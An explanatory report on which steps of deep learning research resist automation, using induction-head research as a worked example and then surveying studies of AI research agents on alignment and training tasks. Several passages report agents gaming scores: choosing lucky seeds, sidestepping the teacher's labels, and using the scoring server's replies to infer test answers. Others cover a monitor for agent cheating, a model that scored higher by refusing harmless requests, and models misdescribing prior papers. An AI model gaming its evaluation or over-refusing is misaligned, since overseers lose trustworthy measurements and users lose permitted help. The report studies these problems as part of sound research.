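# Human judgment in deep learning science: which research steps resist automation

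## How a deep learning finding is made and which steps a script can repeat

Deep learning science studies how neural networks train, generalize and compute. A finding is a claim about any of these, together with the evidence for it. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but nobody writes the millions or billions of numerical weights that hold its inner workings. Researchers therefore study networks somewhat as biologists study organisms, by measuring them, removing parts and watching them develop.

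A training run produces one network. A program starts with random weights, feeds the network batches of data, and adjusts the weights after each batch to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. The program derives its random choices, such as the initial weights, from a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different networks, so careful researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds. People compare models using a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule.

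Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. An attention head is a small unit within a layer that moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the earlier ones, and it carries over information from the tokens with high weights. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A mechanism is the computation by which a network produces some behavior, described so that a person can follow and test it.

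Two kinds of software can take over parts of this research. A fixed pipeline is a script that runs the same experiment and computes the same measurements on any model someone gives it. A research agent is a language model with tools, which plans experiments, writes the code, runs it and interprets the results over many steps. Unlike a pipeline, an agent can decide halfway through that it has been measuring the wrong thing.

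### A worked example: induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that one kind of attention head may account for most of language models' ability to learn from the text they are given. Their paper is unusually open about who had which idea.

An induction head continues repeated patterns, whatever tokens they contain. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Mrs" last time and makes the model more likely to produce it. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. The later one, the induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

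Olsson and colleagues first had to decide what they meant by in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues used an older, broader definition, in which the loss falls as the context gets longer, so a model predicts late tokens better than early ones. This definition let them avoid choosing particular tasks, and they accepted that it doesn't isolate any specific behavior. They then measured in-context learning with one number, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They chose those two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and checked that other positions gave similar results.

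The work began with a bump in a loss curve. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first saw it in a two-layer model, thought of asking which tokens' loss changed most over the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. Changes in training settings can also bend a loss curve, but the researchers checked the schedule of those settings and concluded that it did not explain this bump. When they compared the model before and after the bump on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they found that most of the change was in repeated text. The model had become better at finishing "Dursley" and worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

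Across models, in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-layer circuit, showed neither change. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" remarks that one would naively expect gradual improvement, and more of it in larger models. The jump was therefore an anomaly, a result that conflicts with what researchers expect from their current understanding.

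Co-occurrence is weak evidence of cause, so the authors designed an intervention. An induction head needs two layers only because it has to know which token preceded the one it attends to. They changed the architecture so that every head could use that information directly. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. They also removed heads one at a time from small models, more than 50,000 times in all. In attention-only models, they found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

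"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed attention heads from its full-scale models. It rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium, correlational". It calls how far one can infer from small models to large ones "a matter of judgment", and it offers the rival explanation that other circuits that combine heads across layers might form at the same time and also contribute to in-context learning.

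### What became a script

The reusable software from this work is a short script. It generates 25 random tokens, repeats the sequence four times, and records how strongly each head attends, at each token, to whatever followed that token's earlier copies. It then averages the result over ten such sequences. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot do well by relying on which words usually go together.

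Four years later researchers still use nearly the same test. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) applies it to speech recognizers built around a language model, with this formula:

$$PM(l,h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a^{l,h}_{t,\;t-N+1}$$

Here *l* and *h* are the layer and head numbers, and *N* is the length of the random sequence (50 tokens), which the model receives twice in a row. The term *a* with subscripts *t* and *j* is the share of attention that the head gives from position *t* to position *j*. The first copy of the current token is at position *t* − *N*, so the token that came next is at position *t* − *N* + 1. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

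The formula is the same for any transformer, and the score has now been computed for many of them. *Induction Mosaic*, an undated web page, maps it for every head in about 40 open-source models. Users of the TransformerLens software library can look for induction heads by passing a model, a text and the name "induction_head" to a function, which is documented in *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, with a finder that sorts the heads by a precomputed induction score.

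The script still depends on small human judgments. The 2022 test puts a special start token before the random sequence because some heads that matched patterns on real text scored abnormally low without it. Someone had to know from other evidence what those heads did to see that the scores were wrong.

The cutoff is another such judgment, since a script can rank the heads but people decide how high a head must score to count as an induction head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) takes the 50 highest-scoring heads, and describes the score as a "behavioral proxy" for a mechanism that one should in principle demonstrate directly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scores all 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pattern matching and on copying, and counts the seven that lie above the 95th percentile on both. That cutoff always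 passes about 51 of 1,024 heads on each score, and if the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. The count of seven therefore depends a good deal on the choice of cutoff.

The induction score can also miss some of the behavior it is meant to detect. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a viewer for attention patterns to examine heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head looked like an ordinary induction head until they noticed that it attended most strongly at the word "gleam", which had not appeared earlier in the text. From "gleam", it attended back to the line break after "dream". The head was matching on sound and copying the line break that had followed the rhyme. An induction score compares tokens, so it does not register matches by sound, and the researchers found this one by looking at examples.

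### The steps in order

The induction-head work divides into six steps. The table shows what a fixed pipeline can do with each step once the original researchers have finished.

| Step | In the induction-head work | Can a fixed pipeline repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Deciding that in-context learning was worth study and that the bump might explain it | No |
| Measurement | Devising the in-context learning score and the score for heads | It computes both scores but cannot devise them |
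| Experiment | Removing heads; altering the architecture | Yes, on any suitable model, once someone has designed the experiment |
| Noticing | Seeing the bump and taking it seriously | Only if someone has specified in advance what counts as unusual |
| Interpretation | Saying what the heads compute and how much they explain | No |
| Write-up | Six arguments, each with a rating of its strength | It fills in plots and tables, but does not make the argument |

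The research did not follow this order exactly. Researchers noticed the bump before they asked the question about it, went back and forth between steps, and changed the definition of an induction head along the way. In their previous paper, the Anthropic researchers had used the name for a loose cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They tightened the definition in 2022 because they wanted to look for induction heads in large models, where analyzing the weights directly was much harder.

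Repeating experiments by script is useful. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with one training run each, so their data cannot separate the effect of an architecture from the effect of the random seed. Running more seeds would take computing time but no new idea. The paper's list of unexplained curiosities shows the limits of repetition. In a six-layer model, one head fails the test for induction heads, yet removing it changes the model's predictions much as undoing the bump would. Scripts had already produced every number the researchers had on this head, but the researchers left the question "What is this head?" unanswered.

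Later research has advanced by asking questions that the score was not designed to answer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, asked why the heads appear when they do. They proved that, for a simplified transformer on a minimal task, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. They then observed that three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence, and that the time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) re-examines the original interpretation by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The two kinds are distinct but correlated, which makes it harder to attribute in-context learning to either one.

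### Two meanings of "resists automation"

When people say that a research step resists automation, they may mean that nobody can write it down as a procedure in advance, or that today's research agents do it badly. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the other.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of knowledge that people cannot put into words in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers but usually cannot say how. Someone who feels that a bump in a loss curve matters is plausibly in the same position, and if they cannot state the rule they are using, they cannot put it into a script.

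*You and Your Research*, a talk the mathematician Richard Hamming gave at Bell Communications Research in 1986, is probably the richest attempt to state the rules for choosing a question. Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions, and a large part of his answer was that most of them do not work on important problems. He considered a problem important only if one has a reasonable way to attack it, which is why physicists at Bell Labs did not work on time travel or antigravity, however great the rewards of success. This is good advice, but to follow it a researcher must already be able to tell a reasonable attack from a hopeless one. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi called rules of this sort maxims, which help people who have some of the skill but cannot replace it in people who have none.

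Researchers now use the term "research taste" for the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites Hamming for the idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the term slightly more broadly to include interpreting results.

Neural networks now recognize faces, Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, very well. They learned to do so from examples, without anyone stating the rule. So a tacit step can't be written as a fixed pipeline, but a trained model might still be able to do it. Faces may be an easy case, since a system can learn from millions of them and the right answer is known at once, whereas good research questions are few and it can take years to see that they were good. That is a reason to expect slower progress in automating the choice of questions, but it doesn't show that automating that choice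 is impossible.

Whether agents do a step badly is an empirical question, and the answer can change within months. Jaffe and Sherburn had models choose experiments on a given problem while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, already exceeded their expert baseline, the best result that skilled people reached under the same conditions, even though no script could have chosen the experiments. Agents can also do badly at steps that are trivial for a script, such as copying a number correctly from a log file into a report. Kanke cites studies in which agents reported results that did not match their own code.

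The tasks that laboratories delegate to agents are only limited evidence of what agents can do. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation organization METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A company might keep those decisions because agents make them poorly, or just as easily because it wants a person to be accountable for the money.

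## What research agents achieve when success is a number

Research agents have had their clearest successes on verifiable tasks, where a program can score the result without human judgment. The agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs it, and keeps it only if the score improves. A fixed program could do every step except propose the change, so these tasks test whether a language model can propose changes that improve the score.

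### The loop in its simplest form

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a very simple research agent called autoresearch in March 2026. In each round, the agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, reads the score, and either commits or reverts the edit (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, *AutoResearch-RL*, 2026). The score is the model's loss on text it did not train on, in bits per byte. Because every run lasts five minutes, the agent can compare a large model with a small one by their scores alone.

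*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, these changes sped up its training by 11%. Only about 3% of the experiments produced something worth keeping. That would be a poor rate if each experiment took a week, but a failed experiment took only five minutes.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that also search automatically for better models and settings. The loop is indeed old, but AutoML systems tend to choose their next attempt by random variation or simulated evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent could read papers, learn from its earlier experiments and write arbitrary code.

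Karpathy still influenced where the agent looked. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that for a second round he told it to draw ideas from a related project, modded-nanogpt. The agent produced new pieces of architecture as well as tuned settings, and the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop on three training tasks and logged all 1,197 trials, of which the agents kept 45. The agents cut the training time of an image classifier by 4.6%. They also raised a small language model's benchmark score by 38.7%, although the starting score came from a single run. On the language model task, one agent found that the attention code was slow and rewrote it, and later agents used the time saved to train on more data.

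Agents seem to find more improvements when they can read the record of past trials. In runs of 200 trials on the third task, agents with access to the record found 16 improvements, while agents without access found three. So the agents were probably learning from their results as well as guessing. Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as novel as the original transformer.

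### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test more ambitious than tuning a training script. Agents worked on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one.

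Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researcher's job is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

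$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here *P*<sub>method</sub> is the student's performance after training with the new method, *P*<sub>weak</sub> is the teacher's performance, and *P*<sub>strong</sub> is the student's performance after training on the true labels. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with true labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels were right 80% of the time, a method that brought the student to 75% would score 0.75.

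Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They shared findings and code on a forum, and their best method scored 0.97. The comparison is uneven because the agents had far more working hours and could invent methods, but such a large gap is hard to explain by effort alone.

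The agents' methods were mostly intuitive. One method, which scored 0.78, uses the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate with the improved student.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test set and probably includes some luck. Transfer to new data is better evidence of how well the methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second method tested scored 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse. The researchers allowed themselves to retune the settings for the new data but not to change the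 methods.

Wen and colleagues also applied the method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the strong model's judgments too crudely. They also say that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

The agents repeatedly tried to game the score. On the math data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents kept whichever random seed scored best, and some used the scoring server's replies to work out test answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the old ones. Anthropic says the researchers detected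 and disqualified these entries.

The agents did better when they were given a loose starting direction and could choose their own steps. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different direction, such as reweighting the data. A team without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored slightly less than three times the human baseline, well short of the directed team's 0.97. In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose the steps themselves, they often tested the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment before running full training.

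Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here because each training run took less than two hours and produced a numerical score. It would be much less plausible for research where one experiment takes a month or nobody agrees on how to score the outcome.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the loop more broadly in August. They picked ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, they chose three to five sets of benchmark tasks and a small open model with room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

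In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing its results. A second model checked the code against the paper and the rules, which forbade training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Training with that method then ran for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, so the agents never saw the test questions.

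The score resembles PGR. For each benchmark *b*, it measures the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes, and it then takes the geometric mean over all *n* benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^{\text{base}}}{1 - s_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

A method must improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero, so one that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions.

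The best methods closed 26% of the gap on sycophancy, the lowest result, and 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal), the highest. The agents were optimizing for the benchmarks that produced these scores, so the withheld tests matter more. Each of the ten failures had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

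The longer online version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gives reasons for caution about the size of these gains. On deception, the winning method scored 5.7 in the audit, where lower is safer, against 7.5 for the untrained model. But a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, so the top method was not measurably safer than the middle one. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

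Using several benchmarks was also essential, because agents given only one can improve their score on it without fixing much of the underlying failure. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another.

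In an early trial closer to real use, the agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. Both figures come from the audit the agent was optimizing for, which favors the agent's result.

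The monitor detected less cheating than in the weak-to-strong study. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Agents against human researchers

In the August study, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Interpreting this comparison requires knowing how the researchers collected the human ideas.

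Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people through the data company Surge AI. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, averaging 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, including its objective and data, in a web form. A second expert reviewed each description. Chen and colleagues then implemented the method, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it. Participants had no chance to use the score to fix problems and try again.

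The 20% is the average of six untested proposals. The 85% is an average over several runs, but it includes only the best of roughly 150 methods from each run, and the agents improved those methods by reading scores along the way. The 20% is not an expert baseline because the people who made the proposals did not work under the same conditions as the agents. Chen and colleagues also say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

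The best human proposals were much closer to the agents. In a plot of the deception results, Chen and colleagues mark human ideas at 51% and 68%, compared with 82% for the agents in that run. The idea at 68% appears to have failed the check on general abilities. If the average of 20% includes both ideas, the other four must have scored about zero, since six ideas averaging 20 total 120, and these two add up to 119. An idea that scored zero was not necessarily bad, because a geometric mean is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, and a researcher might notice and fix that on a second attempt.

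The best human proposal on deception and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question, using the model's own honest answers as targets. They differ mainly in refinements. The human proposal describes its settings as starting values to tune, whereas the agents could tune theirs over repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test of the ideas themselves. They started each of 30 fresh agent runs from one human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On disguised harmful requests, the researchers also tried giving five agents five different human ideas. The agents still converged within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

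This result seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where different starting directions helped a lot. The studies used different models and problems, and the August agents began with a literature survey, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The August result suggests that the first idea makes little difference when each attempt takes few resources and the score is informative. Unlike Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, neither study separates choosing experiments from running them, so the result is weaker evidence about whether agents choose experiments well.

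### What people supplied

In both studies the agents proposed methods, wrote code, ran experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. The table below lists the work that people did.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-failure study |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose weak-to-strong supervision, partly because it has a single objective measure of success | Chose ten known failures and a model with room to improve on each |
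| Metric | Adopted PGR and removed shortcuts from the data | Chose the benchmarks, inspected examples by hand, designed the combined score |
| Held-out tests | Reserved the math and coding data; ran the production trial | Withheld a benchmark for each failure; added the audit and the larger models |
| Deciding what to believe | Disqualified gamed entries; judged the production gain to be noise | Set the rules for cheating and for selecting a method; rejected a direct comparison with people |

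In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the last of these by reviewing the suspected cheating, but people had decided what would count as cheating.

Defining the metric took the most foresight, because a score can fail to measure what people intended. In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring version reached 48 points, partly by refusing more harmless requests, while the best version that passed every check reached 22. Chen and colleagues had limited such refusals in advance, because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Without that limit, the loop would have selected a less helpful model and recorded it as a success.

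AI systems' proofs of theorems fit the same pattern. Someone had already stated the claim, and a computer or a mathematician can check the proof, so the systems could succeed without choosing the question or judging what the result meant.

People can also use the loop to answer their own questions. To learn whether the training objective or the training data matters more for reducing sycophancy, Chen and colleagues reran the search with some options forbidden. Agents limited to ordinary supervised training closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could choose any data. When they could also use an objective that trains the model to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, they reached 18.7%, and with no restrictions they reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model, but together the figures support the conclusion that the objective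 mattered more than the data here. People came up with the question and the restrictions, and the agents supplied at least 150 methods per run.

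## Coming up with a research question

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problem before any agent started work. Scientists rarely discuss how to choose one well. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Alon (2009) compares problems by feasibility (roughly how long the work would take) and interest (how much verifiable knowledge it would add). A researcher can drop any problem that is worse than another on both measures. The choice among the rest depends on the person, since a beginning student needs an early success and the head of a new lab may want a problem that lasts ten years.

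A good research question has no answer yet, its answer would change what people believe, and a feasible experiment could settle it. The induction-head question met all three conditions. Nobody had explained the bump, an explanation would tie a general ability to a particular circuit, and the researchers could test that explanation on small models.

### Whether a question is still open

A researcher with an idea may ask a language model whether anyone has already studied it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 questions from highly rated papers at that year's Conference on Language Modeling. The papers were published after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' searches, so the models could not find any work that had already answered the questions.

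Each system assessed each question twice, in separate sessions. In one session, it answered an ordinary request from a researcher asking whether the question had "already been studied". In the other, it received the papers it had found for that answer and had to reply yes or no, with a probability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open when it had to reply yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. For the other five systems, the gap between these two figures was between 30 and 62 percentage points.

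According to most of the unclear answers, the question was still open but earlier work had answered most of it. One question was whether a model can better predict what private details a person will reveal in conversation if it has seen a few of that person's earlier choices. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." It cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When the model had to answer yes or no, it answered no.

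Some hedging is fair, because an open question can still be a small step beyond earlier work. But the models often misdescribed that work. In 43 cases they described a cited paper as answering the question or as differing from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. An independent check rejected 34 of these descriptions, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

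Someone who relies on such answers will tend to undervalue open questions, and the error runs in one direction. When the model had a published paper that answered the question, 88% to 100% of its ordinary answers plainly acknowledged this. Closely related work seems to cause the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The problem is therefore worst for questions close to active research, where a newcomer is likely to be looking.

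It is unclear how much this changes real decisions, since the readers in the experiment were also models. After reading an answer that did not plainly describe the question as open, 84% of them advised the researcher to explain how the project differed from earlier work, compared with 23% after reading one that did. They almost never advised dropping the project.

Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but less often described open questions as open in their ordinary answers.

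Zyskind's remedy replaces the model's freely written final answer with a fixed template. The model first gives its yes-or-no judgment and checks each cited paper against the question. The template then presents the judgment, what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and the other papers as related work. With the template, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open rose from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to state their judgment first helped much less. It raised the share across all six systems from 52% to 63%, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

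Asking which published studies have addressed a question, and what they found, is simpler than using the template and may work nearly as well. When Zyskind did this with a separate set of 30 open questions, Astra's share of plain answers rose from 3% to 80%, compared with 83% for the template. Neither method corrects a wrong judgment. When all the systems read the same papers, Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly judged that 18% of the open questions had already been studied, and its answers in the template would state the same error more clearly.

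### What agents propose after reading a paper

Checking whether a question is open is easier than thinking of one. In *rTaste*, Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing that had appeared in August and September 2026, so recently that few people could have followed them up. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a lead. In each run, the agents could read the paper and its code and search the literature before choosing their own questions and proposing five small experiments, each with a hypothesis and a numerical threshold for the result. One of the 84 runs failed at the start, and the others produced 415 proposed experiments.

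A separate agent coded and ran every experiment, including those the proposing agent had ranked last. Each experiment ran on one GPU for at most 45 minutes. Three models then audited the results. An experiment counted as sound if it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, as valuable if the auditors' median rating was at least 2 out of 3, and as new if neither of two other models found close prior work. Three model reviewers also estimated how many of ten researchers in the area would have thought of the idea among their first ten follow-ups.

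| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 |
| Ran and produced a result | 412 |
| Sound | 369 |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 |
| Also non-obvious and beyond the source paper | 73 |

The agents had little trouble with feasibility, at least at this small scale. But only about 60% of the sound experiments answered their question, meaning that the reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or was mixed. The rate was 74% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 38% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, although the two models' experiments were sound equally often.

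The experiments could easily be new because the source papers were only weeks old. Kanke also had each model list ten obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, and 44% of the experiments matched one of them. One source paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. In all eight runs, the four larger models first wrote down the same experiment to check that argument.

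The reviewers classified 66% of the experiments as building on the source paper, 24% as checking one of its claims, and 5% as opening a new direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. The experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, but the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study for them more often. Teams did not propose measurably better experiments than single agents.

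Models assigned all of these labels, and the study had no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The two novelty judges often disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 found close prior work for 28 experiments, while GPT-6.1 Sol found it for 117, so the count of 194 depends a good deal on which model judges. The auditors caught eight of ten defects that another model had planted in copies of the experiments, which is some evidence that they can recognize unsound work. Recognizing a valuable question is harder, and Kanke cites a test in which models matched experts' preferences among research proposals little better than chance.

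The 5% is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. A researcher who had to propose five 45-minute experiments after reading a paper would probably stay close to the paper too.

### Forecasts and first choices

An experiment is worth more when its result is hard to predict, and a researcher who can forecast results well wastes less time on experiments with foregone conclusions. Before anything ran, the agents in *rTaste* stated the probability that each result would pass its threshold. Kanke scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

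$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the stated probability, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails, so a lower score is better.

The agents' forecasts scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored using only how often results had passed on the other six papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the source paper and the five plans, did about as well. The difference (the agents' score minus the copy's) was −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.009, so the agents' own searches and reading of the code gave them no measurable advantage. Part of the reason may be that each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, and so contained much of what its author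 knew.

Whether a result passes its threshold depends on how strict the threshold is as well as on what the experiment found. Results passed in 25% of the sound experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and in 52% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, largely because the OpenAI models set stricter tests. For example, four runs tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis, but only three passed. Those three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points, while the fourth had set it at 8.

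The agents also ranked their five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Their first choice was the one that the auditors valued most in 38% of runs, compared with 20% for a random pick. Always picking the experiment the agent wrote down first would have done only 3 percentage points worse, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15, so Kanke found no evidence that ranking helped.

The agents tended to write obvious experiments first: the first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, compared with 35% for the fifth. In nearly half of the runs, the agent also ranked its first experiment highest. Alon calls taking the first problem that comes to mind a common mistake, and he does not let new members of his lab commit to a problem for three months. However, the agents knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them. They might have ranked more carefully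 if the ranking had decided how to spend a budget.

### Staying close to the source

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) did compare agents with people, but they did not carry out any of the agents' ideas. They had agents generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to mathematics. Each idea started from five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. Tang and Yang measured how far apart ideas and papers were with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts have vectors pointing in similar directions.

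Two agent ideas from the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for two human papers, a consistent but modest difference. The distance to the five starting papers was also smaller for the agents' ideas (0.322) than for later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). This second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because a human paper can cite one of the five in passing and be about something else, whereas the agent received all five as its starting point.

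Tang and Yang had a language model compare each agent-generated idea with the five papers the agent started from. The model found a new method in 90.4% of the ideas but a new research question in only 10.5%. In computer science and the natural sciences, the agents almost always kept an existing question and changed the approach. The low share of new directions in *rTaste* fits this pattern.

The difference remained even though every setup's prompts called for novel ideas. One setup, Agent Laboratory, instructed its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved almost as far from the starting papers as human work did (0.382), but they anticipated the next year's popular topics less well than the average setup's did. Four of the five models were fairly small open ones. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced an even narrower range of ideas, but the models in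 *rTaste* are newer and might do better.

### Matching what researchers did next

Research ideas can be compared with the papers a research community later writes, which avoids relying on a judge's opinion of each idea. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers that appeared between January and August 2026.

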